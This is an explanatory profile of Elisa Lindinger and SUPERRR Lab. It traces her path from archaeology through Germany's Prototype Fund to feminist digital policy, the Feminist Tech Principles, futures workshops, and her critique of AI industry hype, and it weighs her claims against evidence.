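# Elisa Lindinger and SUPERRR Lab's feminist, public-interest critique of AI governance

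## Who is Elisa Lindinger, and how did she come to found SUPERRR Lab?

Elisa Lindinger is a technology researcher and campaigner in Berlin. In 2019 she and Julia Kloiber founded SUPERRR Lab (SUPERRR), an independent non-profit for feminist digital policy, meaning technology policy that aims to reduce injustice and redistribute power, starting with the groups digitisation harms most. Lindinger has since become a critic of the artificial intelligence (AI) industry. She argues that its promises about the future distract from present harms, and that people should decide what a technology is for before adopting it. The second idea predates her work on AI and goes back to her years in Germany's open-source movement, which promotes software whose code anyone may read, use, change and pass on.

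### From archaeology to open source

Lindinger trained as a prehistoric archaeologist, in a specialism she described to the technology site HackerNoon as very niche and very data-driven. It led her to statistics, databases and machine learning. *Elisa Lindinger*, a speaker profile from the Berlin digital society conference re:publica, gives the most detailed account of this period. She studied 3D scanning of artefacts and machine learning on archaeological data, and she designed research databases for the Musawwarat Graffiti Archive and for the German Archaeological Institute's work at the pyramids of Meroe in Sudan. She then joined the IT department of HTW Berlin, a university of applied sciences, where she helped set up a research centre for culture and computer science.

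Lindinger had worked with machine learning before she criticised the industry built on it, and she told HackerNoon that she has nothing against the mathematics. That work came before the large generative models she now mainly criticises. It gives her a grounding in the statistics, which is not quite the same as experience building those systems.

After several years in universities and as a freelancer, Lindinger moved to the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, a non-profit association that works on open data, open-source software and open government. Much of its work is civic technology, meaning digital tools for public life and for citizens' dealings with the state. Kloiber also worked there and, according to Superrr Lab's *The Contributors*, founded Code for Germany, a civic-technology network, and the Prototype Fund, a public grant scheme for open-source developers. Lindinger became the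 fund's director.

Her published biographies do not give the dates of her directorship. FrOSCon's *Elisa Lindinger*, from the programme of a free-software conference, places her at the fund in 2017, and re:publica's 2018 programme lists her as the fund's head. Since SUPERRR was founded in 2019, she probably led the fund between about 2017 and 2019.

### How the Prototype Fund works

The German research ministry pays for the Prototype Fund, whose official name is "Software Sprint", and the Open Knowledge Foundation runs it. The fund pays individual programmers, whereas public research money in Germany normally goes to companies and universities.

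In its first round, the Prototype Fund received 479 applications, 32 of them from women, and funded 16 projects with up to €47,500 each, according to its *Evaluationsbericht Förderrunde 1*. The organisers had asked for applications from individuals, but opened the scheme to teams after finding that many people preferred to work in small groups. Each call from the second round to the seventh also had a special theme. One was "Artificial Intelligence beyond the hype", which Lindinger gave as the current focus in her Speakerinnen profile, *Elisa Lindinger*. The organisers later concluded that such themes had reduced the variety of ideas and dropped them from the eighth round onwards, according to the fund's *Zwischenevaluation der 8. Runde*.

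Under the Prototype Fund's current rules, set out in *How to apply?*, adults can apply if they live and pay tax in Germany and are self-employed at least part-time. Teams of up to four can apply if they form a simple partnership based in Germany, though members may live elsewhere in the European Union. Companies, associations and universities cannot apply. Individuals can receive up to €47,500 for six months and teams up to €95,000, and recipients must publish the results under an open-source licence.

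Applicants answer a short set of questions online, including which social issue they want to address. Staff from the fund and from DLR Projektträger, which administers research grants for the ministry, draw up a shortlist. A jury of specialists then judges how new each idea is, whether the applicants can build it in six months, and how many people would benefit. The jury proposes 25 to 30 projects, and the ministry makes the final decision.

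The money comes with coaching in subjects such as design, licensing and project management. In *Small seeds* (2025), a talk at FOSDEM, a free-software conference in Brussels, two of the fund's staff said it pays for hours worked, not milestones reached. A developer who hits a technical problem, or who learns from users that the plan was wrong, can change course without losing income. The speakers also said that the first 16 rounds drew more than 4,000 applications and awarded €16.6 million to 387 projects, about €43,000 each.

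One of the 387 was Collectives, an add-on for Nextcloud, the open-source program for storing and sharing files on one's own server. Its developers came from a community close to shared-housing projects. They already kept their documents in Nextcloud and wanted a shared knowledge base linked to those files so that the group could organise itself. A software company would probably not have looked for that need. It turned out that businesses could also use the tool internally. The developers now work at Nextcloud, where they maintain Collectives for their old community and develop it further for other users.

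The fund's staff chose that example to show the scheme at its best. Law & Orga, software from the Refugee Law Clinics, had a more difficult history. The clinics received money from Google and the Robert Bosch Stiftung before the Prototype Fund grant, and from two other foundations afterwards. Those later grants were for the clinics' work as a whole, and the clinics paid for the software mostly by diverting part of them.

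### What happens when the six months end

Both of the main evaluations found the fund weakest at keeping software in use. Technopolis Group's *Evaluation der Fördermaßnahme "Software-Sprint"* (2023) concluded that the fund had promoted software for the common good and had reached people whom ordinary grant programmes miss. It found room for improvement in keeping the software in use and in connecting developers with the people they were building for.

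Two years later, Schulze Schleithoff (2025) measured the problem in *Zwischenevaluation des Prototype Fund*. She checked the public code of 46 projects from rounds 15 and 16. All showed activity just after the funding stopped, but only half were still publishing code more than two months later. Of the older projects, from round 15, 41% were still publishing code after six months. She also interviewed 26 grant holders some weeks after their funding ended. Nine were continuing through unpaid work, eight reported no funding or too little, and one had found a new grant. About a third of the projects had not yet reached any of their intended users.

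These figures could overstate or understate the funding's success. Schulze Schleithoff works for the Open Knowledge Foundation, though not on the team that looks after the grant holders, and the interviews were voluntary. A single small change can also make a project look active in this kind of count. But a prototype that its developers abandon after learning that the idea doesn't work is not obviously a waste of €43,000, because prototypes are partly meant to test whether an idea works.

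The ministry relaunched the scheme in 2025 and plans to fund about 100 more projects in four yearly classes until 2029. Up to 15 projects in each class can now win a "Second Stage" of four more months, worth up to €31,667 for an individual and €63,333 for a team. This money is mainly for finding users, building a community and arranging future finance, with little for new code. According to the fund's timetable, applications for the third class closed on 30 November 2026, and the second class finished its regular six months the next day.

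But the new scheme dropped civic technology, which was the closest of the old scheme's four subject areas to public life. About half the applicants in the old scheme's last two rounds had chosen it. The new scheme concentrates on data security and software infrastructure, the areas in which Technopolis Group had rated projects as most likely to last. The jury still considers social benefit.

### Who pays for code that belongs to nobody?

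The usual case for government funding of software starts from digital infrastructure, the shared software, standards and services on which other digital products depend. Much of it is open source and fits economists' definition of a public good, because one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else and nobody can be shut out. A company that builds its product on a free encryption library gets the same library whether or not it contributes to the upkeep. Every user therefore has a reason to wait for someone else to pay, and the market supplies less maintenance than the users together would find worth buying.

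Nadia Eghbal popularised the comparison with physical infrastructure in *Roads and Bridges*, a 2016 report for the Ford Foundation. She wrote that nearly all software relies on free public code, which is like a road in that anyone can use it and it needs regular repair. Roads, however, normally have an owner who must repair them. The Ford Foundation's *Critical digital infrastructure research* points out that open code belongs to no single party, so maintaining it is no one person's job. Often one volunteer does it. The standard example of the danger is Heartbleed, a flaw found in 2014 in OpenSSL, the encryption library that protected much of the web's traffic.

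The theory alone doesn't explain why so much open infrastructure exists. If nobody had a reason to contribute, there would be hardly any. Volunteers write code because they need it or enjoy it, and companies pay for the parts that matter to their own products, as Nextcloud did with Collectives. The case for public money is therefore strongest for fixing old code, checking its security and writing its documentation, which neither group wants to do.

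In *Roadwork Ahead*, a study published in June 2020 with Kloiber and the historian of technology Katharina Meyer, Lindinger turned to the people who do this work. The Ford Foundation supported the study, one of thirteen research projects that it and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation had chosen to fund. The three researchers wanted to know what infrastructure projects need from funders and how those needs differ from those of projects that make applications for end users.

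They interviewed 26 contributors. Superbloom's *What is open digital infrastructure*, the published extract, describes their search for people who write technical standards, turn the standards into software, or run the resulting services. They concentrated on developers concerned with security and resilience. Many avoid GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, because they prefer decentralised alternatives. Most earlier research had missed them because it drew on GitHub's data, which are easy to query.

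According to Implicit Development Environments' *Roadwork ahead*, the central finding is that the community's strengths are also a source of its problems. Projects run on trust and self-motivation, so many have little formal structure and attract a narrow range of people. Asendorpf (2020) gives the details in an article about the study, also titled *Roadwork ahead*. Newcomers often read mailing lists for more than a year before they dare to take part. Established members see this as proof of commitment, but it favours people who had a computer in their youth and have time to spare. Programmers who would rather write code end up handling accounts, events and public relations. Many of them see formal rules as a threat to their freedom.

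The researchers advised funders to pay for community management and professional moderators, and to find sponsors to take over financial administration. They thought scholarships for under-represented groups would correct the imbalance only temporarily. The interviews are useful evidence of how insiders see their projects, but twenty-six interviews with a deliberately chosen group cannot show how common each problem is. Because the researchers interviewed contributors, the account of what keeps newcomers out also comes from people who had managed to join.

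*Roadwork Ahead* also bears on the main objection to the scheme Lindinger had directed. If the shortage is in maintenance, six-month grants for new prototypes look like the wrong remedy, and might make things worse by adding more code that nobody maintains. The fund's own staff conceded much of this at FOSDEM, where they spoke of a "software grave". They defended the grants by arguing that every established project started small, and that a cancer patient or a volunteer on a sea-rescue boat often knows better than a company what software is missing.

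Germany also set up a second, larger fund, the Sovereign Tech Fund, which pays for the security and upkeep of open-source software already in wide use. It began with nine pilot projects in November 2022 and had €11.5 million to spend in 2023, according to its report on the pilot. The European Commission's Interoperable Europe portal lists total funding of more than €24.6 million for over 60 projects. That is about €400,000 per project, more than nine times the average Prototype Fund grant.

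The two funds answer the objection for prototypes and critical infrastructure, but not for tools in between. A tool with a few hundred users is too old for a prototype grant and too obscure to count as critical infrastructure. The Second Stage covers only four months of that gap, for at most half of a class, but it does pay for the non-coding work that *Roadwork Ahead* found programmers doing reluctantly.

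### "What for?"

By the time the study appeared, Lindinger had co-founded SUPERRR Lab. She told HackerNoon that she had enjoyed her work on open data and open source, but that the question of what it was all for kept bothering her. "Openness is not a goal for me," she said. "It's a tool." She and Kloiber wanted to work towards a more just and equal society, and she said no existing organisation had room for their ideas.

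Open-source licences partly explain the complaint. By definition they allow any use, so the same library can serve a refugee law clinic and a company that sells surveillance to border police. Someone whose goal is openness has succeeded in both cases. Many people in the movement would defend this neutrality, because if code were free only for approved purposes, someone would have to decide which purposes to approve. Her old employer had considered purpose too, since the Prototype Fund chooses projects partly by their social benefit. But such a fund can only consider what each piece of software is for. Lindinger wanted to ask the same question of digital policy as a whole, including whether a given technology should exist.

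Lindinger was still part of the Open Knowledge Foundation after she co-founded SUPERRR, according to a later version of her re:publica profile.

Lindinger and Kloiber are the managing directors of SUPERRR, a non-profit organisation. The Ford Foundation was an early funder through *Roadwork Ahead*, which Superbloom's *Building a toolkit for funders to grow their digital infrastructure portfolio* describes as a partnership with SUPERRR. The organisation does research and policy work, has drawn up feminist principles for technology with outside activists and designers, and runs projects in which people imagine the futures they want. When Lindinger began receiving many invitations to talk about AI, she politely declined most of them, then wrote a public explanation based on the question she had brought from open source.

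## What does SUPERRR mean by feminist digital policy, and how does it put it into practice?

SUPERRR Lab states in a slogan on its website that digital policy is social policy. Hiring software affects who earns a wage, a benefits website affects who gets help with the rent, and spyware on a phone affects who is safe at home. If technology distributes income, power and safety in this way, a digital ministry makes social policy even when it doesn't intend to. Governments more often treat digital policy as a branch of economics and judge it by growth and efficiency. SUPERRR wants digital ministries to start with the people who fare worst.

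Lindinger made this argument in March 2025 on Purple Code, a podcast about feminist views of digital society. According to HSLU's *New Purple Code Episode with Elisa Lindinger*, a summary from the Swiss university where one of the hosts works, she considers the social framing crucial and asks how campaigners can "define our own playing field". The framing affects who has to justify themselves. Someone who worries about benefit claimants looks like an obstacle to progress when the debate is about competitiveness, but if it is about social policy, the company selling the software has to explain how claimants would benefit.

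Lindinger uses "feminist" to cover more than policy for women. Her approach is intersectional, meaning it looks at how disadvantages such as sexism, racism, ableism and poverty combine in one person's life. In Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Society as a whole will benefit from feminist digital politics*, Ellen Ehmke, an expert at a foundation that funds SUPERRR, gives the example of a disabled person in the countryside, who may have both a slow connection and software they cannot operate. Fixing only one of these problems would not be enough.

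SUPERRR defends everyone's privacy and free expression against states and companies, as ordinary digital-rights work does, but it also looks at how one rule affects different people. For example, the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Exploring intersections* (2023), a commentary on feminist foreign and digital policy, describes online abuse driving women out of public life, and moderation tools silencing Black and queer users who push back against racism. Simply calling for less moderation to protect free speech, or for more to protect safety, would do little for a Black woman who receives abuse and then loses her account for answering it.

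In *A Feminist Reminder in Times of Digitalisation* (2023), Hanna Völkle, a social scientist, and Lindinger reject the popular "add women and stir" approach. They argue that campaigns to recruit women into tech mostly serve employers who are short of programmers, and don't address the causes of exclusion. They want legal rights, and the resources that marginalised communities need to take part in decisions. They go a little too far in saying that including women "is not feminist", since they also suggest that the lack of women and other marginalised groups may explain why innovation policy favours technology so strongly, in which case recruiting them would make some difference.

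A harder problem is how much digital policy can do. In *5 Questions for…Elisa Lindinger, Co-Founder SUPERRR Lab*, an interview for the German development ministry's digital platform, BMZ Digital.Global, Lindinger said that the best, and perhaps the only effective, way to reduce discrimination through AI is to work for fairer societies. One could reply that the effort should then go into housing, wages and schools. The answer is presumably that software can worsen an unfair society faster than housing policy can improve it. That justifies checking new systems for harm, but it doesn't show that technology policy is a good tool for redistributing power, which is the more ambitious half of SUPERRR's aim.

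### The Feminist Tech Principles

In 2022 SUPERRR launched twelve Feminist Tech Principles, guidelines for people who make technology or technology policy. Four members of its team, including Lindinger and Kloiber, developed them with 21 outside collaborators. According to SUPERRR's biographies, these included Felix Reda, a former member of the European Parliament, and Nighat Dad, who runs a digital-rights organisation in Lahore and was then on Facebook's Oversight Board. Robert Bosch Stiftung paid for the work. The group borrowed openly from earlier lists, such as the feminist principles of the internet that about 50 people first drafted in 2014. It took the principles' four levels from Valerie Hannon, who writes about education.

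SUPERRR Lab's *The Feminist Tech Principles, Iteration 1* starts with the planet and ends with the individual. In shortened form, the principles are:

| Level | Principle |
|---|---|
| Global | 1. Question what a technology optimises for, and link climate action, colonial history and social equity. |
| | 2. Make supply chains visible, end exploitative work and share profits fairly along the chain. |
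| | 3. Replace short innovation cycles with durable, open technology that respects the planet's limits. |
| Societal | 4. Build technology around the needs of communities, ahead of maximum profit. |
| | 5. Treat accessibility as a human right, and build with marginalised people, not for them. |
| | 6. Set red lines for harmful technology, with procedures for feedback, evaluation and veto. |
| | 7. Credit the people whose work and ideas a technology builds on. |
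| | 8. Let anyone build on public investment, and value maintenance at least as much as innovation. |
| Interpersonal | 9. Design online spaces to counter hate speech and disinformation, with effective ways to report abuse. |
| | 10. Ask for consent that is voluntary, informed and reversible. |
| The self | 11. Let digital identities change over time and defy fixed categories. |
| | 12. Give people control over how, why and for how long others use their data. |

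Some of this, especially the emphasis on openness and maintenance, continues from Lindinger's open-source years. The sixth principle departs from the neutrality of open-source licences, because a red line forbids some uses.

*Data Feminism for AI* (Klein and D'Ignazio, 2024) is a close academic parallel to SUPERRR's list. It restates the seven principles of their 2020 book, *Data Feminism*, for AI research and proposes two more, on environmental impact and consent. SUPERRR had included both subjects two years earlier. It had also drawn on the book, so the agreement between the two lists is not independent support for either. But the additions suggest that SUPERRR had noticed something missing from the book's original list.

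SUPERRR then turned the principles into a card deck, which anyone can download, print and cut out. SUPERRR Lab's *The Feminist Tech Card Deck* describes cards that each carry a quotation and questions about a principle. Players draw a card and share their answers. QR codes lead to explanations and examples, and players can write their own principles on blank cards. What Design Can Do's *12 principles for a feminist internet* calls the principles a must-read, and Science Gallery London's *Feminist Tech Card Deck* presents the deck as a resource.

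### A welfare office buys a scoring system

Suppose a welfare office wants software that scores each claim for the likelihood of fraud, so that staff can check the highest scores first. A conventional review would check whether the office may lawfully use the data, whether it stores the data securely and whether claimants can appeal. The software could pass that review and still direct most of the checks at the same few groups. In *Wer schreibt die Zukunft?*, an article in the journal *Femina Politica*, Mosene (2025) draws on Virginia Eubanks's research in the United States to explain why. Poor families leave more traces in government databases than rich ones, so software that learns from those databases has more data that can count against them. *Not my AI*, a discussion paper from Harvard's Carr Center, goes further and argues that welfare states adopting such systems are likely to be expanding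 surveillance of the poor.

Under the fifth principle, the office would bring in claimants and disability groups before it wrote the tender. They might point out that a cleaner with three employers has an irregular monthly income, which the software could mistake for a warning sign. In her commentary in SUPERRR Lab's *Accessibility, equitable participation and representation*, digital-rights researcher Chenai Chair suggests also using the principle to assess whether, and how far, such groups took part. A strict assessor would want to see which of the groups' objections changed the specification.

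The sixth principle would let the office refuse a technology. In SUPERRR Lab's *No to progress at any cost*, Sarah Chander, a campaigner at the network European Digital Rights, claims a right to "review, revoke and refuse" technology. The office could therefore review a system without having to buy it, and leave a contract if the checks turned out to target the wrong people. Chander considers technology for policing, mass surveillance and border enforcement inherently harmful. The principle has no test for whether fraud scoring is a form of surveillance or just an audit, and it leaves open who holds the veto.

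In SUPERRR Lab's *Design for informed consent*, Elena Silvestrini and Naomi Alexander Naidoo, who both work with survivors of abuse, object that providers often demand consent in exchange for vital services. A claimant who has to tick a box to get the rent paid has not freely consented. Under the tenth principle, the office could offer a check by a human, with no delay or penalty. Otherwise it should stop calling the ticked box consent and rely on a law that limits what it may do with the data. European data protection law already points towards the second option, because it treats consent to a public authority as doubtful when power is clearly unequal.

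Here the principles conflict. To find out whether the scores discriminate against disabled or migrant claimants, an auditor needs to know who is disabled or a migrant. Under the twelfth principle, claimants could withhold that information, and those with the most reason to distrust the office probably would. It is also unclear what starting from the most harmed requires. If the software paid 95 of every 100 claimants faster and wrongly delayed the other five, scrapping it would protect the five but make the other 95, who are also poor, wait longer. The principles are useful for finding questions the office would not have asked, but they include no way to rank the answers. SUPERRR calls the list "only a snapshot" and invites changes, but any list this broad will contain conflicts.

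### Taking it to the ministries

SUPERRR Lab's *Towards a Feminist Tech Policy* announced that SUPERRR would use the principles to develop a policy for politicians and non-profits during 2022. SUPERRR Lab's *Tätigkeitsbericht für das Jahr 2023*, its activity report, lists the results: a framework for feminist digital policy, a website with a growing set of case studies, and *Policy Building Blocks*, a free guide in German and English. The guide adapts technology assessment, the established practice of studying a technology's likely effects before adopting it. Readers use it to analyse how a digital policy proposal would affect different groups and social and global justice. SUPERRR wrote it mainly for people active in politics, but also for campaigners and researchers.

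SUPERRR also went to officials in person. In May 2023 it ran a workshop on digitising public administration, published the recommendations and took them to people working in administration. In December the Foreign Office invited it to hold another on AI and fundamental rights. Lindinger spoke about gender and technology at the UN Commission on the Status of Women in March 2023, as part of the German civil society delegation. She and Kloiber had earlier worked with Lorena Jaume-Palasí on an expert study of recruiting software for Germany's third gender equality report, according to SUPERRR Lab's *Superrr News*.

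The government's 2022 digital strategy promised to address feminist digital policy, but Ehmke pointed out that it attached no measures or indicators of success to the phrase. It also left out cyberstalking. She didn't call the strategy a victory, even though she had good reason to, since her foundation had funded the principles.

At re:publica in 2018, Lindinger was still speaking about how the Prototype Fund could foster grass-roots innovation. By 2022 SUPERRR was discussing "feminist lessons from the digital frontier" there with Ehmke, the climate campaigner Michelle Thorne and Hera Hussain of Chayn, a non-profit for survivors of abuse. re:publica (2023) announced a collaboration with SUPERRR on that year's programme. In *Rebooting*, an interview with SUPERRR, Winchell (2023) quotes advice from Hussain and Thorne to people in the tech industry. Hussain told them to read, donate and have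 difficult conversations, and Thorne, borrowing from the writer Toni Cade Bambara, added that they should make the revolution irresistible.

### How a futures workshop runs

SUPERRR's futures work is roughly meant to make it irresistible. In Open Future's *Developing, maintaining and caring for new structures*, Kloiber argued that campaigners spend too much time reacting to events and preventing harm, and need "bold visions" of their own. Lindinger speaks of "futures" in the plural because many are possible. SUPERRR uses the term "futures literacy" for the ability to imagine several possible futures, judge them and work towards the preferred ones. The work overlaps with speculative design, in which designers make objects, images or stories from an imagined world so that people can debate whether they would want to live there.

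HOLO's *Feminist Tech Futures* follows one workshop, which Kloiber and her colleague Quincey Stumptner led at an autumn school on AI. The participants split into four groups, drew a card from the deck and discussed its question in relation to a principle of their choice. Then they each wrote down a value for the future and interviewed the others about it while making one another friendship bracelets. Finally, they picked a value and a principle and imagined a future based on them. One group invented the Papaya Republic, set in Colombia in the year 3000. The economy has stopped growing, Europe is making reparations, and everyone may take one long-distance flight every five years. Papayas are popular but scarce, and people get only as many as the land can sustainably supply.

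The rationed papaya raises a serious question, because people have to say how they would share out scarce goods. But Kloiber and Stumptner also wanted participants to identify the actions that would bring their futures about, which is hard to do for the year 3000. HOLO also criticizes the format, arguing that whoever writes the question on the card has already set the terms of the discussion. The blank cards only partly solve this problem.

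The later workshops draw on a wider set of methods. In spring 2024 SUPERRR and its partner Futures Probes started a pilot programme with twelve organisations, including Wikimedia and HateAid, which supports victims of online abuse. The programme led to SUPERRR Lab's *What If?*, a "political imagination toolkit". Participants examine the stories they take for granted about the past and present, and who has the time and standing to shape the future. The toolkit also includes physical and visual exercises, reflection and a recorded meditation. One method, from the designer Mushon Zer-Aviv, is for times when people struggle to imagine any future at all. The aim is to turn the resulting visions into strategies. SUPERRR now uses these tools in its workshops, according to SUPERRR Lab's *Political Imagination Toolkit*.

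Zer-Aviv led a workshop on anti-fascist futures in February 2025, with 40 participants. In June SUPERRR Lab wrote about another workshop, on "postcapitalist" technology, which looked at digital services that put users' rights and health before profit. In October 55 people from different fields came to its second Digital Futures Gathering. SUPERRR Lab's *Three Things We've Learned at SUPERRR in 2025* (2025) describes them looking for ways to keep people safe from gender-based violence online without relying on the logic of prisons, but it includes no proposals from the gathering. Feminists disagree about this question. A woman whose former partner has put spyware on her phone, for example, may well want the police to help. For 2026 SUPERRR planned more workshops, including a series on AI in Berlin libraries.

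### Who comes, and what changes

People who sign up for a workshop on anti-fascist futures probably already agree on a lot. Center for Artistic Activism's *All about our political imagination workshops with Mushon Zer-Aviv* describes a similar series, whose participants wanted to escape exhaustion and imagine a just world with "like-minded folks". That is a good reason to hold a workshop, but a vision shared by like-minded people is weak evidence of what the public or welfare claimants want. *Deliberations Toolkit*, by Harris, Barry and Revez, lists other ways to recruit, such as drawing lots, matching the mix of people in wider society, or approaching under-represented groups directly. SUPERRR comes closest to the last, since its pilot programme included a Romani feminist library and a young Muslims' network. Drawing lots would cost more, but it would show what people who disagree think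 of the ideas.

Little research has examined whether such workshops achieve anything. Blanke and Cascelli (2026) developed a similar method with fourteen participants. *Belonging, Care, and Repair*, an account of a comparable exercise in Britain, acknowledges that the group was small and leaves open which policies the results might inspire.

SUPERRR's effect on law is even harder to show. Its 2023 activity report lists events, publications and invitations, and the closest it comes to showing an effect is noting that other organisations and the media took up the case studies. Ehmke's complaint that the government had no indicators of success applies here too. *Revisiting Digital Policy Through a Feminist Lens* (Tzvetkova, 2025) reviews recent legislation on cyber violence against women and online hate speech, but many organisations campaign on those subjects, so SUPERRR's share would be hard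 to work out.

SUPERRR replies that real change often takes a generation or more. It says it learned this from the data workers it collaborates with, who sort and moderate data for tech companies and see their campaign as for those who come after them. The reply is reasonable, since few movements could have shown a changed law after six years. But it would also excuse a method that doesn't work, so a shorter test would help. SUPERRR could publish what became of the recommendations it took to administrators in 2023, or point to one bill that changed after somebody applied *Policy Building Blocks* to it. A generation is also a long time for a small organisation to survive. In *Imagining technological futures*, a Vienna master's thesis on feminist technology activism, Osterlow (2022) reports that many of the websites she was studying disappeared during her research, and that some of the groups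 stopped work or turned into something else.

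## Why does Lindinger reject the AI industry's promises, and does the evidence support her?

Lindinger explained her reasons in a September 2025 post, "AI and Unlikelihood". She wanted to say what she thought about AI once and then return to other subjects, but the post spread widely on LinkedIn and revived the subject. The fullest account of her reasoning is an interview article by George Anadiotis, published on his podcast site, Orchestrate all the Things (2025), and on HackerNoon. Anadiotis adds business statistics that are not part of her case.

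Her main target is generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, sound or code after training on large collections of data. She starts with the word "AI", which she thinks lumps together methods that have little in common. Some are useful and well researched, while others carry serious risks and are hard to assess. Anadiotis uses an example from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's book on AI snake oil. If "vehicle" were the only word for bicycles, trains, cars and planes, nobody could discuss a traffic problem properly. The vague term also helps sellers, because a success with one method makes the others look better. Bender (2026) calls this lumping together part of the marketing pitch. The practice may be as old as the term, which Rehak (2025) traces to a 1955 research proposal by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and others, written partly to raise money.

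Lindinger argues that AI hype, by which she means claims about AI's benefits or inevitability that go beyond the evidence, is useful to the people who promote it. By promising that AI will cure cancer or educate the world for free, they can ask for data centres now and put off questions about the electricity, the copied books and the badly paid labour behind the models. They don't have to prove these benefits, even though critics have to document the harms. She also warns that models trained on records of the past will shape our future into a distorted version of that past.

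Lindinger's last argument is about fear of missing out. She comes from hacker culture, where people take technology apart for fun, and she told HackerNoon that when a sales pitch pressures her, she suspects the seller has something to hide. She wants organisations to ask what they want rather than what they have to do. This is good advice, but people can buy a good product for a bad reason. For example, a charity that bought its first computers in 1995 because everyone else had them was probably right to buy them.

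### What SUPERRR refuses and what it allows

SUPERRR Lab calls its rules a "no AI use" policy, but says it uses AI "only in very limited ways". Lindinger limits that use to what she calls secondary functions. Staff may use AI translation to get a quick idea of what a text is about. They don't use AI to translate their own work for publication, or to generate original research, art or other content. SUPERRR hires translators, artists and other professionals for that work.

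Lindinger gives three reasons. The first is about values. She describes feminism as a mandate to work on the world and on ourselves, and says that outsourcing this work to AI "is to shirk responsibility" (quoted in HOLO's *Feminism Will Not Be Automated*, 2025). The second is quality. Language models kept putting terms that SUPERRR avoids back into translations, and someone had to remove them, which she found more work than hiring a skilled translator. The third is data protection, since SUPERRR holds data from partner organisations and can't tell what happens to it inside a commercial application.

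The second and third reasons depend on the product. A better model might avoid the words on a banned list, and an organisation with some technical skill can run an open model on its own server without sending partners' data elsewhere. The data reason also doesn't fit her distinction between translating for a rough reading and translating for publication, because pasting a partner's confidential email into an online translator exposes it equally in both cases. Only the first reason would still hold for an excellent model on a private server, and it applies less to people who don't see their writing as political work.

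Other organisations close to SUPERRR differ on whether to use generative AI. Global Voices, an international media organisation, has a rule similar to SUPERRR's and expects people to do its writing, translation and illustration, partly because language models are not built to be factual. AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns against the irresponsible use of such technology, decided that generative AI can help with that campaign and published guidelines for using it. SUPERRR said it never meant to blame people who use AI, which is a little hard to reconcile with Lindinger's statement in the post that "opting out is the first step of resistance".

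### Fourteen library sessions

The usual remedy for confusion about AI is "AI literacy", knowing enough about the technology to judge it. Lindinger doubts this remedy because she thinks it puts too much pressure on individuals. They would first have to recognise whether they are using AI and what kind, and often they can't, because the provider hasn't told them. Training employees to make up for that is "setting them up to lose", she told HackerNoon. She would rather see tools labelled to show how much they automate and in what way, and people taught basic statistics and probability.

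Marek Tuszynski, who runs workshops at Tactical Tech, another Berlin non-profit, offers some evidence that using AI doesn't teach people much about it. He reports in *Don’t show me your AI. It is rude!* (Tuszynski, 2026) that everyone who comes now uses AI, and that many claim an advanced understanding because they have had ChatGPT for over a year. A course in probability might correct this overconfidence, but labels would not.

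Lindinger said she would leave AI literacy to others and concentrate on futures literacy, but SUPERRR spent much of 2026 talking to the public about AI. It began in January with three sessions at libraries in the Berlin district of Pankow, titled "AI: Power, Myths, Misconceptions". Lindinger, Kloiber and Katharina Mosene of the feminist network netzforma* led the first. About 50 people came to the third, where the speakers gave three-minute talks and then took questions, according to Distillations/Constellations' *AI myths and AI slop* (2026), a newsletter by one of them. Someone asked about the "constitution" Anthropic had just published for its model Claude. They had taken it as a sign that the company was thinking about social effects, but now they weren't sure. A speaker replied that giving a product a constitution was a good example of myth-making. An older man said that everything he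 had heard sounded like society's problems, not technology's, and asked how technology could solve them.

The newsletter admits that people who go out on a freezing January evening to hear about AI myths are not typical. Some had come to all three sessions and wanted to know where the next one was. SUPERRR went on to hold 14 sessions across the city. The one at the Amerika-Gedenkbibliothek was meant to get beyond both hype and fear, according to Rausgegangen's *KI*. SUPERRR also collected eight common myths in a 22-page zine, *Taking a Look at the most common AI myths* (2026). These include the beliefs that there is a single AI, that AI can tell us about the future, that it will take our jobs, and that anyone who doesn't get on board will be left behind.

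### Does AI only reproduce the past?

SUPERRR's *AI Myths*, a post about the first session, says that a model trained on historical data contains the norms of its period and so, "by definition, it reproduces the past". This is wrong as a general claim. Weather models trained on decades of old measurements give useful forecasts for next week. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He found it with Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In May, an OpenAI model had disproved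 a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. Neither result can have been in the training data, because nobody had found it before.

Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). But he would not have got a new proof by guiding a model that could only repeat old mathematics.

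Mathematics is a special case, though, because answers can be checked without relying on what people thought before. Developers can let a model try thousands of approaches and reward the ones that pass the check. But if they use an employer's past decisions to train software that sorts job applications, the "right" answer is whatever the employer decided, and a model that copies an old preference for men scores well. Lindinger was talking about cases like this when she told BMZ Digital.Global that training data are "archives of past decisions". That claim is much better than SUPERRR's later one. She went too far only when she added that we can't expect technology to be better than we are.

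SUPERRR also argues that newer data won't solve the problem, since so much of it is "AI slop", quickly made and usually poor. Its most striking evidence is the claim that large language models had translated 57% of the content on the internet by 2024, often incorrectly. The figure seems to come from *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024), by Brian Thompson and colleagues. They collected 6.4 billion sentences that had a translation somewhere on the web, and found that 57% of them existed in three or more languages. The figure is therefore a share of translated sentences, not of all online content. The poor quality of these translations suggested that machines had made them, but the web data were older than ChatGPT, so the machines were probably ordinary translation software rather than large language models.

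The same study supports a narrower worry, that a model learning a language with little online text may be learning it mostly from bad translations. Machine translations made up a large part of the web text in such languages. The risk is much smaller for speakers of English or German. Models in general kept improving as slop accumulated, so it has not ruined them.

### Are the efficiency gains real?

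In the same early 2025 interview, Lindinger said women may use AI less than men because women are more rational. She said the promised efficiency gains were "not being realized, in fact, quite the opposite". She then said "But seriously", so the remark about women was at least half a joke, though the claim about efficiency was not obviously one.

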